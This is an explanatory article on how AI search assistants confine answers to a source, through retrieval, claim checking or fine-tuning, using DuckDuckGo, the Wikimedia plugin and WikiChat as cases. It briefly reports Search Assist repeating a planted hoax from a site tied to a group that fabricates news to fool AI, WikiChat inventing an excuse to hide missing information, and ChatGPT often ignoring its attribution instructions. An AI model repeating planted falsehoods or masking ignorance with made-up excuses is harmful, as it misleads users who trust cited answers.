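# How AI search products limit their sources: retrieval from a chosen collection compared with training on it

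## Two places an answer can come from: the model's training and its prompt

Some search engines, websites and public bodies offer assistants that answer questions from one named source, such as Wikipedia or a government's official guidance. The search engine DuckDuckGo, for example, offers answers from Wikipedia. A language model writes the answers by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It is usually a general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, trained on a huge mixture of text, although people often assume it was trained only on the named source. When someone asks a Wikipedia-based assistant a question, the product searches Wikipedia and gives the model a few passages along with the question, and the model writes an answer.

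Products do little to help users tell whether an answer came from the model's training or its prompt. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, point out that companies train a few large models and rebrand them for many apps, which hides each model's origin and training from the public. They watched 20 people use Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser. Participants commonly believed that the same question would get the same answer later as long as Copilot's sources had not changed. But the answer also depends on the model, which a company can replace without changing the sources. Citations also made participants trust the answers more, though they felt no need to check them.

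Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed an August 2025 poll of 2,301 American adults. Asked what a chatbot does when it responds, 45% said that it looks up the exact answer in a database, while 28% correctly said that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. Regular users of AI did no better. Chatbots learn these patterns in training, and changing the database does not affect them. If chatbots looked up their answers instead, shrinking the database would reduce what they could say.

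### Weights, training and the prompt

A model's weights are the numbers inside it that are set by training. Most of the training happens in pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns language and facts from a very large corpus, or defined collection of texts. In *Training is not the same as chatting*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) describes several terabytes of material: all of Wikipedia, a scrape of much of the web, books, newspapers and academic papers. Finding the patterns in it takes months of computation. A second phase teaches the model to produce replies that people find useful. This is a form of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts or examples, and it changes the weights again. A typical general model has therefore already been trained on Wikipedia, along with the other material, whether or not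 a product that uses the model also searches Wikipedia.

The weights don't change after training. Willison quotes an engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude: "The model file never changes and is immutable once loaded." Tens of thousands of servers run identical copies of that file. The model computes each answer from the weights and the prompt, which is all the text it gets for that answer: the product's instructions, any retrieved passages, the conversation so far and the user's question. The prompt doesn't change the weights. Willison has heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT, hoping to train a better bot, but every new conversation started from the same file. ChatGPT's memory feature also works through the prompt, by saving short notes about users and adding them to later conversations. A company may keep conversations and train a future model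 on them, but that produces a new set of weights.

A model's parametric knowledge, which researchers also call its memory, is what it can state from its weights alone, with no document in its prompt. In the University of Waterloo course slides *Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Zhong compares a model relying only on this knowledge to a student who has memorised the entire library but may not open a book in the exam.

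*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes several problems with relying on what a model learned in training. Models state false things fluently and with misplaced confidence. In a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues, the models of that time made up answers to between 69% and 88% of questions about the law. A model sometimes gets a fact wrong even when its weights contain the right one. Private documents were presumably never in the training text, and the weights contain nothing from after the cutoff, the date at which the training text ends. Retrieval addresses these problems by adding relevant documents to the prompt. If the builder limits retrieval to one collection, the model still retains what it learned from other sources in training.

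### Retrieval-augmented generation step by step

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds passages relevant to the question and puts them in the prompt, and the model then writes the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced the name.

Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the corpus into passages, often of a fixed length. Lewis and colleagues used passages of 100 words. Fixed-length cuts are fast and predictable, but they break text off in mid-thought, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their review of the field, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. Some newer systems ask a language model where the subject changes and cut there, which requires an extra pass over the whole corpus. The cuts determine which sentences are retrieved together, so if a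 rule is in one passage and its exception is in the next, the model may never receive both in the same prompt.

Next the program builds an index, a searchable copy of the passages. For keyword search, the index lists each word with the passages that contain it and how many times it occurs in each. For search by meaning, the index stores each passage's vector, a list of numbers that gives the passage's position in an abstract space.

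When a question arrives, the system scores passages against it. The classic keyword method, tf-idf, gives each word in a passage a weight that is the product of two quantities. (These word weights have nothing to do with the weights of the model.) Term frequency is 1 + log₁₀ of the number of times the word occurs in the passage, or 0 if it does not occur. Inverse document frequency is log₁₀(N/df), where N is the number of passages in the collection and df is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs everywhere scores zero and a rare one scores high. The question and the passage each become a vector of such weights, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

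$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d}) = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{|\mathbf{q}|\,|\mathbf{d}|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so that a passage doesn't score higher just because it is long.

Jurafsky and Martin score four tiny documents against the query "sweet love". "Sweet" occurs in three of the four, so its inverse document frequency is only 0.125, while "love" occurs in two and gets 0.301. The document "Sweet sweet nurse! Love?" contains both words and scores 0.747. "Sweet sorrow" scores 0.0779 because it contains only the more common word, and most of its vector's length comes from "sorrow", which isn't in the query. "Nurse!" shares no word with the query and scores zero. BM25, a refinement of tf-idf that is still widely used, adds adjustable settings for repeated words and passage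 length.

Keyword scores depend on the person asking to guess the words that the writer used. A passage about adoration would score zero for "love". To avoid this, an encoder, a smaller language model, turns the question and every passage into vectors whose position reflects meaning. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the same encoder handles passages and question, and the system takes the *k* passages whose vectors are closest to the question's, often by the same cosine formula. Vector search handles paraphrase well, while keyword search is safer for names, identifiers and other rare strings. Many systems run both and merge the rankings. Some then add a reranker, a slower and more accurate model that improves the order of the short list. Using it to compare the question with every passage in the corpus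 would take far too much computation.

The product then builds the prompt. In Jurafsky and Martin's sketch, the prompt contains the retrieved passages, then a line such as "Based on these texts, answer this question", then the question itself. Their example asks what year *The Magic Flute* premiered. The model answers 1791, perhaps with a citation to the page. These steps don't involve looking inside the model or changing it.

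### Why the weights stay in the expression

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given everything before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of those steps. For an answer made of pieces *x*₁ to *x*ₙ,

$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question},\text{passages};\ \text{weights}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \text{question},\text{passages},x_1,\dots,x_{i-1};\ \text{weights})$$

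Retrieval changes the passages, which come before the semicolon in the formula, but not the weights, which come after it. Without passages, the formula describes an ordinary chatbot. If a tax manual replaces Wikipedia, the same weights, with the same memory in them, turn the new text into an answer. An instruction to use only the passages is also part of the prompt, so it comes before the semicolon too. It can make the model much less likely to answer from memory, but it cannot delete the memory from the weights.

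Lewis and colleagues found evidence that their system, which retrieved only from Wikipedia, also used what its model had learned in training. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, it correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. A program that could only copy text from the passages would have scored zero on these. Some of the system's correct answers may have relied on clues in the passages, since a passage can help with an answer without stating it.

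A second, more direct observation comes from a test in which the system wrote a quiz clue for "Hemingway" from five passages. As it began a book title, the passage that mentions the title strongly influenced the output, but after the title's first piece, the influence of the individual passages evened out. The researchers then gave the same kind of generator the opening "The Sun" with no retrieval, and it completed the title *The Sun Also Rises*. So the system had used its weights to finish a title that a passage had prompted.

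The passages can still strongly affect the answer. The same researchers listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one, using an index of Wikipedia from one date or the other. When the index matched the year, the system named the right person in 70% of cases for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the later index it named the 2016 holder only 12% of the time, and with the earlier index it named the 2018 holder 4% of the time. Some of the 12% may have come from 2018 articles that still mentioned a predecessor. Changing the index, without retraining the model, changed most of the answers. But this was a small model trained to rely on its passages, and the results may not hold for other models. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) cites studies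 in which language models often ignored supplied text when it conflicted with what they had learned in pretraining.

### From a trained pair to a finished model

The system of 2020 differed from most current products in one respect that bears on the common mistake: its makers did train it for the job. They took a copy of English Wikipedia from December 2018, cut it into 21 million passages and indexed them as vectors. The part that wrote the answers was BART, an existing model with 400 million weights, small by later standards. In one version the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* was a sum over the top *k* passages *z*:

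$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p_\eta(z\mid x)\;p_\theta(y\mid x,z)$$

The first factor is the retriever's estimate that passage *z* is the right one, and η stands for the retriever's weights. The second is the generator's probability for the answer given that passage, and θ stands for the weights of BART, called the "parametric memory" in the paper. Training adjusted the retriever and generator together to make known correct answers more probable, without labels showing which passage to retrieve. Within the retriever, only the question encoder changed. The 21 million passage vectors stayed fixed because recomputing them during training would have taken a lot of computation.

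The system did well for its time, answering 44.5% of Natural Questions exactly, against 34.5% for T5-11B, a model with about 11 billion weights that answered using only what it had learned in training. Training the retriever contributed fairly little. When Lewis and colleagues froze it and trained only the generator, the score on their development questions fell from 44.0% to 41.2%.

Others soon dropped the training altogether. *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Ram, Levine and colleagues, 2023) left the language model unchanged and put the retrieved documents before its input. With off-the-shelf retrievers, this made models of many sizes much better at predicting text, and it also suited models that outsiders can reach only through a company's servers. Developers had arrived at the same method independently. In *How to implement Q&A against your documentation with GPT3, embeddings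 and Datasette*, Willison described searching the documentation, joining the extracts, adding the question and sending the combined text to OpenAI's GPT-3. Willison learned only after publication that the technique already had a name.

That recipe is now the default. Jurafsky and Martin say basic RAG "involves no training", and Tang and colleagues define the method by its "frozen" language model. One reason they give is that the owners of the strongest commercial models do not release the weights, so customers often cannot fine-tune them freely. Another is that fine-tuning, where it is possible, costs more as the amount of text grows and can damage the model's existing abilities.

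Figures for search products are hard to find. The closest come from *Measuring Agents in Production*, for which Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 working AI agents, systems in which a model carries out multi-step tasks. Fourteen of the 20 used off-the-shelf models without tuning their weights, and 17 used closed models. The sample is small, dates from 2025 and came partly from the researchers' own contacts, and most of the agents did something other than answer from a fixed source. But the teams' reasons would also apply to a search assistant, since prompting takes fewer examples than tuning and carries over better to a new model.

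The systems described so far run a search for every question. In agentic retrieval, a more recent design, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Some versions search only if the model judges that it can't answer from its training. This saves time in a general assistant, but in a product that promises answers from one source, any question that skips the search is answered from the model's training instead. Tang and colleagues add that models are poor at judging the limits of their own knowledge. To enforce the source limit, a builder has to make the search compulsory.

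### Ways to limit a source

A builder who wants answers from one corpus has four main options. The cheapest is to retrieve passages from that corpus alone and instruct the model to use only those passages, and to abstain (say that the source does not answer the question) when they do not help. Another is to let the model draft an answer, then check each claim against the corpus and remove those it does not support. Neither method changes the model's weights. A builder with access to the weights can instead fine-tune an existing model on the corpus. The most drastic option is to train a new model from scratch on the corpus alone, as some researchers have done with texts from before a chosen year.

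People who ask whether an assistant is "limited to Wikipedia" may mean any of three things. They may be asking what the product is allowed to cite, and whether the cited or retrieved text supports each claim. A true claim can still be unsupported, and a test that checks only correctness will miss this because a right answer from memory scores the same as one from the source. They may be asking what the model knows, which shows when the retrieved passages are missing, wrong or don't address the question. Or they may be asking how the assistant behaves, including its tone, its readiness to refuse or flatter, its skill at reasoning and the languages it can write. An assistant whose index holds only English Wikipedia can still reply in French because it learned French in training.

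| Way of limiting the source | What the product may cite | What the model knows | How it behaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct it to use only the passages | Passages from the index | Everything it knew before | As earlier training left it, apart from what the prompt asks for |
| Check its claims against the corpus | Text that passes the check | Everything it knew before | Drafts as before; the check alters what the user sees |
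| Fine-tune it on the corpus | Nothing, unless the builder adds an index | Its earlier knowledge, altered by the new text | Open to change, since the weights change |
| Train from scratch on the corpus alone | Nothing, unless the builder adds an index | What it learned from the corpus, plus any leakage | Shaped by the corpus and by any later training |

Leakage, in the last row, is knowledge from outside the intended limit that gets into the training data unnoticed, for instance through a modern preface in an old book. In the two lower rows, the source is in the model's weights, so the model cannot trace a given sentence to the passage it came from. A product that needs citations therefore needs an index as well.

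When builders combine these methods, the word "fine-tuned" in a product's description may mislead. One common kind of fine-tuning trains the model on questions paired with retrieved passages and correct answers, so that it gets better at answering from whatever passages it receives. Fine-tuning on the source text itself aims to change the information stored in the model.

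## DuckDuckGo's answers from Wikipedia

In March 2023 DuckDuckGo launched DuckAssist, a feature that used Wikipedia to answer questions in a few sentences above the ordinary search results. DuckAssist is a useful example of a product that limited its source without training a model on it, because the company has publicly described most of the steps.

DuckDuckGo's founder, Gabriel Weinberg, recounted the history of DuckAssist on the company's podcast, *Duck Tales* (January 2026). DuckDuckGo had long shown the opening of a relevant Wikipedia article beside its results, but users kept asking for the answer instead. The company had tried to find the answer automatically, with partial success. It began work on DuckAssist as soon as ChatGPT came out in November 2022, because a language model could pull the answer out of a few paragraphs of Wikipedia. The models came from other companies. "We're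 not building a foundational model ourselves," Weinberg said, meaning a large general model that other products rely on.

### What DuckAssist sent to the model

At launch, DuckDuckGo's DuckAssist searched the most recent full download of Wikipedia, which was at most a few weeks old, and occasionally a related site such as Britannica. A program picked out the sentences that seemed most relevant to the question. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic then summarised those sentences, and DuckAssist showed the summary with a link, often to the specific section of the article. DuckDuckGo said that the two companies would not train their models on its users' queries.

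DuckDuckGo selected sentences because the feature could summarise only a limited amount of text. Developers measure such limits in tokens, the pieces of text that a model takes in and predicts. A token is often a short word, and sometimes part of a word or a punctuation mark. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI made available to developers that same month, could handle 4,096 tokens, including both the prompt and the answer. Many Wikipedia articles are longer than that. DuckDuckGo's post did not specify which models it used.

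Wikipedia also determined when DuckAssist appeared. It was most likely to appear for questions with a straightforward answer in Wikipedia, such as "what is a search engine index?", and less likely for matters of opinion, such as "what is the best search engine?". It did not appear for questions about events more recent than the download. Users who were fairly sure that Wikipedia had the answer could add the word "wiki" to make DuckAssist more likely to respond.

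### One question worked through

DuckDuckGo has not published its prompt or its scoring method, so this example is an illustration with invented sentences, scores and wording. Suppose that someone asks "what is a search engine index?" and that the system searches by meaning, with an encoder that gives the question the vector (3, 2, 0). Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough here. The index holds these five sentences, among millions of others:

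| Sentence in the index | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine index is a stored list of words, each with the web pages that contain it. | (4, 2, 1) | 0.97 |
| Without an index, the engine would have to scan every page again for each search. | (2, 2, 1) | 0.92 |
| A crawler follows links between pages and copies their text for the index. | (1, 3, 1) | 0.75 |
| In a book, an index lists subjects with their page numbers. | (2, 0, 3) | 0.46 |
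| An index fund holds the shares in a market index. | (1, 0, 4) | 0.20 |

The scores come from the cosine formula. For the definition at the top of the table, the calculation is

$$\frac{3\times 4+2\times 2+0\times 1}{\sqrt{3^2+2^2+0^2}\;\sqrt{4^2+2^2+1^2}}=\frac{16}{\sqrt{13}\,\sqrt{21}}\approx 0.97$$

The system keeps the best three sentences and builds a prompt:

> Answer the question in one or two sentences. Use only the numbered sentences. If they do not answer it, write NO ANSWER.
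>
> 1. A search engine index is a stored list of words, each with the web pages that contain it.
> 2. Without an index, the engine would have to scan every page for each search.
> 3. A crawler follows links between pages and copies their text for the index.
>
> Question: what is a search engine index?

This prompt is roughly 100 tokens long. A typical answer would be: "A search engine index is a stored list of words showing which web pages contain each one. It lets the engine answer a search without scanning every page again." This answer is about 30 tokens long, and the first two sentences in the prompt support all of it. The model could write it without using facts about search engines from its training, but it needed that training to understand the question, leave out the sentence about crawlers and write good English.

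Now suppose the article's definition begins "It is a stored list of words", because the previous sentence has already named the subject. On its own, the definition does not mention search engines. The encoder gives it the vector (1, 1, 3), and its score falls to 0.42, just below that of the sentence about books. The prompt now contains the three sentences about scanning, crawlers and books, but no definition of a search engine index.

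The model might follow the instruction and write NO ANSWER. It might give the correct definition from memory, which would be true but unsupported, and the user would still see a Wikipedia link beneath it. Or it might combine the retrieved sentences: "A search engine index lists subjects with their page numbers, so that the engine does not have to scan every page." This is wrong, although almost every word comes from those sentences. A user who clicked through to the article on search engines would find the right definition. The article was in the index, but the search did not select the sentence containing the definition.

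DuckDuckGo predicted this failure in its launch post, warning of errors if its "relevancy function" left out key sentences. It also expected mistakes when Wikipedia was wrong and when a question was too complex to answer in a summary. Users had to press a button to generate an answer on a new topic, but if DuckAssist had already answered a question on the topic, the answer appeared automatically for later users, so a single bad retrieval could have misled many people.

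### The claim that summarising reduces invention

DuckDuckGo claimed that limiting DuckAssist to summarising Wikipedia and related sources "greatly diminished" the chance that it would make things up. The company explained that a generative model produces text in response to any prompt, whether or not it "knows" the answer. A model given the relevant sentences can rephrase them instead. This reasoning is plausible because the index swap by Lewis and colleagues had already shown that retrieved text can strongly influence answers.

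However, DuckDuckGo published no error rate with the claim. To measure the effect, it would have had to ask the same model the same questions with and without the Wikipedia sentences, and count the invented statements in each set of answers. "Greatly" could mean a fall from 20% to 2% or from 20% to 10%, a difference that would give users reason to treat the product differently.

Even a low error rate for DuckAssist would not have shown how much the source limit contributed, because DuckAssist also favoured easy questions and gave short answers. Together, these two choices would reduce mistakes even in a chatbot with no passages in its prompt. Researchers have measured the accuracy of other chatbots that answer only from Wikipedia, but those systems work differently. The claim also covers only invented information, so DuckAssist could still have misled users by faithfully summarising a mistake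 in Wikipedia.

Ewa Sobula, who works on the product, later said on the DuckDuckGo podcast that the percentage of incorrect answers was "really low", but the company has still not given a figure. She said that staff judge large sets of queries and answers by hand, and retest them over time, instead of leaving the judgement to AI. Hand-checking is a better basis for the claim than reasoning alone, but Sobula did not say whether reviewers also confirm that the cited pages support each answer.

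### From Wikipedia to the web

In July 2024 DuckDuckGo announced that DuckAssist now used sources beyond Wikipedia. *Duck.ai and Assist*, a 2025 article on the German technology site heise, reported that the feature had used only Wikipedia until it left its beta test, but the company's own announcement dates the change earlier. The feature is now called Search Assist and draws on the web in general.

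After the change, the system had to find suitable pages across the web and extract the relevant text, but the model still wrote a short answer from the text in its prompt, so DuckDuckGo did not have to train a model on the new sites. Adding a source by fine-tuning would have meant collecting its text, running the training and testing the new weights, then repeating the process when the source changed. With retrieval, a page can contribute to an answer as soon as the system can find and fetch it.

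Weinberg said DuckDuckGo gathers the pages behind its answers independently of Microsoft, using its own crawler (a program that visits web pages and copies their text). According to DuckDuckGo, the ordinary links on the same results page still come largely from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. An answer may therefore be based on a page that is not among the links below it.

DuckDuckGo can also change the model without changing the sources. In 2025, heise listed five models that DuckDuckGo used: GPT-4o mini and o3 mini from OpenAI, Llama 3.3 from Meta, Mistral Small 3, and Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic. By June 2026, only Mistral's was still on the list in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026), and newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic had replaced the other four. Both lists include models for DuckDuckGo's separate chatbot, Duck.ai,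 so they don't show which model writes Search Assist's answers.

### Search Assist in 2026

According to the DuckDuckGo podcast, by January 2026 Search Assist appeared on about a quarter of searches and DuckDuckGo's older Wikipedia box on about a tenth. Users can set Search Assist to appear often, sometimes (the default), on demand or never. In the third quarter of 2026, DuckDuckGo began showing it more often for searches in French, Italian, German, Dutch and Spanish (DuckDuckGo, 2026). The company also added a single button to its browsers that turns off all its AI features.

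DuckDuckGo deliberately limits both the length of its answers and the number of sources. In *9 ways DuckDuckGo's Search Assist Differs from Google’s AI Overviews*, Weinberg describes a typical answer as two brief sentences with two sources. Weinberg says it uses few sources because a lot of overlapping information can confuse language models, and because people are more likely to click on a source when there are only a few. The text is short to leave less room for made-up information.

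Simple arithmetic supports the point about length. If each claim in an answer has a probability *e* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the probability that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

Short answers are less likely to contain an error, but only because they make fewer claims. If, for example, each claim had a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with two claims would have a 4% chance of containing an error, and an answer with ten claims would have an 18% chance. A short answer may also leave out an exception that the user needed. Users can press a "More" button for a longer answer, but the model generates it from scratch, so it can introduce new errors or contradict the first answer.

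Moving from Wikipedia to the web let Search Assist answer more questions but exposed it to less reliable pages. In June 2026 it gave users the false answer that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. The answer cited a false article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). Press reports linked the false story to a Reddit group whose members make up news to mislead AI systems. DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". The company corrected the result and planned further updates.

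Dellinger partly excuses DuckDuckGo because other companies make its models, and if those models pick up false information, its answers will be wrong too. The citation suggests that the error came from retrieval instead. The false article was among the retrieved text, so the model could repeat the story without having been trained on it. An instruction to use only the retrieved passages would not have helped, because one of them contained the falsehood. At least part of the answer would also have passed the test of whether the passages supported it.

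The original DuckAssist would probably have shown nothing, because it did not appear for questions about events more recent than its copy of Wikipedia, and Trump's supposed death on June 7 was less than three weeks before the error was reported. Wikipedia contains errors and hoaxes too, but its editors can remove them before the next download. DuckDuckGo got fresher answers by moving to the live web, but it lost those editors and the delay that gave them time to make corrections. A system that searches the live web may find a false page before anyone has corrected it.

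### How publishers opt out

Once Search Assist drew on the wider web, publishers needed a way to keep their pages out of it. DuckDuckGo uses a separate crawler, DuckAssistBot, to collect pages for Search Assist, while its crawler DuckDuckBot serves the search engine in general. Publishers can therefore refuse the first and still admit the second. They do so in robots.txt, a public file on a website that tells crawlers which pages they may visit. Two lines are enough to block DuckAssistBot from a whole site:

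```
User-agent: DuckAssistBot
Disallow: /
```

The change takes effect after 72 hours and does not affect the site's place in ordinary search results, according to a guide to crawlers from the company Temso, which cites DuckDuckGo for both points. The file cannot block crawlers by itself, so it works only if DuckDuckGo obeys it, which Weinberg says it does.

Withdrawing a page is simple because the system keeps the page's text separate from the model. Known Agents' *What is DuckAssistBot?* describes a crawler that fetches a page when a user asks a question it could help answer. If the crawler isn't allowed to fetch the page, the page's text doesn't reach the prompt. In a system that uses a stored index, the operator can delete the page's passages so that later searches don't return them. Neither case requires changing the model. The page's facts may still appear in an answer if another site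 has copied them.

A page that was part of a model's training text is much harder to withdraw. Training on a page makes small changes to a very large number of weights, and these mix with the changes from all the other pages. No set of weights belongs to that page alone, so nobody can delete its contribution the way they could delete a stored passage. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the page, which takes months of computation for a large model. Researchers have proposed faster methods, known as machine unlearning, that adjust the weights to suppress chosen material. It is difficult to show that these methods have removed the material completely, because a model that no longer repeats a fact when asked directly may still give it when the question is worded differently.

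Temso reports that DuckDuckGo says it does not use pages collected by DuckAssistBot to train AI models, so allowing the crawler should not add a site's content to any model's weights. Blocking the crawler can withdraw a site from retrieval, but it does not remove the site's content from a model already trained on it. If OpenAI or Anthropic trained a model on a publisher's articles before the publisher blocked DuckAssistBot, the model may still retain some of their content. Search Assist could then repeat a fact from one of those articles while linking to a different site.

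## Two chatbots held to Wikipedia, by instruction and by checking

DuckDuckGo published no error rate for its answers from Wikipedia, but two other projects from 2023 measured theirs. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, built a plugin that gave ChatGPT passages from Wikipedia with instructions to answer only from them. Researchers at Stanford University built WikiChat, which lets a model answer from memory, then checks each claim against Wikipedia and drops the unsupported ones.

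### The Wikimedia Foundation's ChatGPT plugin

Plugins were add-ons that let outside organisations give ChatGPT new functions. The Wikimedia Foundation released its plugin in July 2023 as an experiment. According to the Foundation's *Exploring paths for the future of free knowledge* (2023), it let ChatGPT search Wikipedia for current information and summarise what it found. The Foundation did not train its own model on Wikipedia. Pham and Florez (2024), in *Wikipedia ChatGPT plugin experiment summary*, explain that training a model is expensive and takes a lot of expertise, while using someone else's chatbot let the Foundation learn quickly and cheaply.

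ChatGPT first decided whether to use the plugin, based on the user's question and the Foundation's description of the plugin. If it did, the plugin ran Wikipedia's ordinary search and returned 12 passages from the four most relevant articles. Under the plugin's instructions, ChatGPT was to summarise an answer using only these passages, link to the articles and add a licensing disclaimer.

The Foundation's staff then judged a sample of answers. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Future Audiences/Experiments* reports preliminary results of 84% for relevance, 85% to 89% for accuracy, depending on who judged, and 68% for attribution. Relevance meant that the answer was on topic, whether or not it was right. Accuracy meant that it was true according to Wikipedia. Attribution meant that ChatGPT had followed the instructions to credit Wikipedia and link to it. Pham and Florez note that the relevance score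 may reflect Wikipedia's search more than the model.

So ChatGPT failed to follow the attribution instructions about a third of the time, which is a reason to doubt that it always used only the passages as instructed. The accuracy score can't show whether it did.

Answers in English were generally more accurate and better attributed than those in German, French, Japanese and Russian. In Russian and German, accuracy was between 30% and 70%, and the Russian answers did not credit Wikipedia at all. Pham and Florez warn that the samples in these two languages were small and that individual judges may have lowered the scores.

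They advise readers to take all the numbers "with a grain of salt". Staff randomly sampled questions from the plugin's logs and had ChatGPT answer them again. The judges saw these new answers, which may differ from the ones users had received. Pham and Florez, like DuckDuckGo, give no score for the model without the passages.

A September 2023 survey found that users considered the plugin accurate, but only 71 people took part, all in English. They reached the survey through a link in ChatGPT's answers, so it missed anyone who had already stopped using the plugin. Some very active Wikipedia editors who tried it complained of irrelevant or inaccurate results. Pham and Florez suggest that editors may expect more than the average reader does. Editors may also be better at spotting mistakes.

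The plugin handled about 500 to 1,000 questions a day in its first month, though the Foundation had hoped for thousands. Only paying ChatGPT subscribers on desktop computers could use it. Use declined from mid-September and fell to almost nothing in mid-November, when OpenAI replaced plugins with customised versions of ChatGPT called GPTs. The Foundation had avoided the cost of building a model, but it could not keep its experiment running after OpenAI stopped supporting plugins.

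### WikiChat's seven stages

An instruction to use only the passages is most likely to fail when the passages don't contain the answer. Semnani, Yao and colleagues (2023) observe in *WikiChat* that models then tend to make things up. But they still wanted to keep some of what a model can contribute from memory. For example, when asked whether Apple will remain a big player in technology, GPT-4 can combine points about the company's finances, customers and research that don't all appear in any single passage. WikiChat treats such an answer as a set of suggestions to check.

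The main version used GPT-4 without changing its weights. For each reply, WikiChat sends GPT-4 a series of prompts, most of which include a few worked examples:

1. The model writes a search query based on the conversation, and notes whether the user needs recent information, information from a certain year or neither. A search program fetches three passages from Wikipedia, each of at most 120 words.
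2. The model picks out the relevant parts of those passages and turns them into bullet points.
3. The model answers the user from memory, with no passages in its prompt.
4. The model splits this answer into separate claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own. A phrase such as "last year" becomes a date, for instance.
5. The search program fetches two passages for each claim. The model decides whether they support the claim, refute it or give too little information, and WikiChat keeps only the supported claims.
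6. The model drafts a reply from the bullet points and the surviving claims.
7. The model scores the draft for relevance, naturalness, repetition and correct handling of time, then revises it.

If the search finds nothing relevant and no claim passes the check, WikiChat skips the draft. It sends the words "Sorry, I'm not sure" to the last stage, where the model rewrites them to suit the conversation.

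### One claim followed through

The prompt for the fifth stage includes an example to show the model how to judge a claim. In the example, a user who has just watched Mauna Loa erupt in Hawaii asks when the eruption started, and the chatbot answers March 25, 1984. The claim, rewritten to stand alone, becomes "The last eruption of Mauna Loa started on March 25, 1984".

The search returns passages from two Wikipedia articles. One describes an eruption from March 25 to April 15, 1984, which matches the chatbot's date. The other describes a later eruption that began on November 27, 2022, so the claim about the last eruption is false. The example labels the claim as refuted, and WikiChat would drop it.

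The rewriting in the fourth stage makes this possible. The chatbot's own sentence said only that "it" started erupting on that date, which the article about 1984 would seem to support. The error shows up once the claim specifies the last eruption.

The check also depends on the search. If the search had found only the article about 1984, the model would have had a matching date and no evidence of a later eruption. It might still have rejected the claim, because the prompt requires full support. Removing the wrong date also doesn't supply the right one. For that, the search in the first stage would have to find the article about 2022.

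In the researchers' tests, GPT-4 made an average of 2.4 claims from memory for each reply, and 62% of them passed the check. The pass rate was 80% for well-known topics, 55% for obscure ones and 44% for recent ones. Each reply therefore had about 1.5 checked claims from memory to draw on, along with an average of 4.0 bullet points from the search, so about 27% of the material came from the model's memory. The check keeps only the claims for which WikiChat finds support in Wikipedia, but the model's earlier training still influences which facts come up.

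WikiChat does not check what the model adds in the last two stages. In one conversation, a user asked whether the characters in the film *M3GAN* face any specific ethical dilemmas. WikiChat had found no relevant information, so the last stage received "Sorry, I'm not sure". The model turned this into a reply that the film does raise ethical questions about AI, but that it didn't want to spoil the plot. The first claim was unsupported and the second was a made-up excuse for the missing details, but Semnani and colleagues present the reply as an example of WikiChat conceding that it does not know.

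### How accurate WikiChat was

To test WikiChat, the researchers chose 20 Wikipedia articles in each of three groups. The well-known topics, such as Barack Obama and Gmail, had at least 16 million page views each, while the obscure ones had fewer than 1,000. The recent topics were among the most edited articles of early 2023, after the models' training cutoffs. For each topic, GPT-4 played a curious user who had seen only the article's title and first sentence, and each chatbot gave five replies.

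GPT-4 then split the replies into claims, 5,974 in all for the seven chatbots in the test. Three paid workers compared each claim with passages from Wikipedia and decided by majority whether the passages supported it. When they found too little information, the researchers searched the rest of Wikipedia themselves. The score was the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supported:

| Topics | GPT-4 from memory | WikiChat using GPT-4 | Gain in percentage points | Atlas |
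|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 94.9% | 98.8% | 3.9 | 90.6% |
| Obscure | 56.0% | 94.6% | 38.6 | 86.5% |
| Recent | 47.5% | 98.5% | 51.0 | 89.4% |
| All | 66.1% | 97.3% | 31.2 | 88.8% |

This score, which the paper calls factual accuracy, measures whether Wikipedia supports a claim. True claims by GPT-4 counted as errors if Wikipedia didn't mention them, while WikiChat had already removed most such claims from its own answers. This probably exaggerates WikiChat's lead, though GPT-4 did invent a great deal. Asked about the 2023 Australian Open men's final, it described an exciting match between "Player A and Player B". After the simulated user supplied the players' names, GPT-4 made up the score.

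WikiChat made more claims than GPT-4 overall, 3.6 per reply against 2.5, so its higher score doesn't come from saying less. A chatbot could do well on this test that way, since the score covers only the claims it makes. WikiChat did sometimes hold back, finding nothing relevant for about 1% of replies on well-known topics, 19% on obscure ones and 18% on recent ones.

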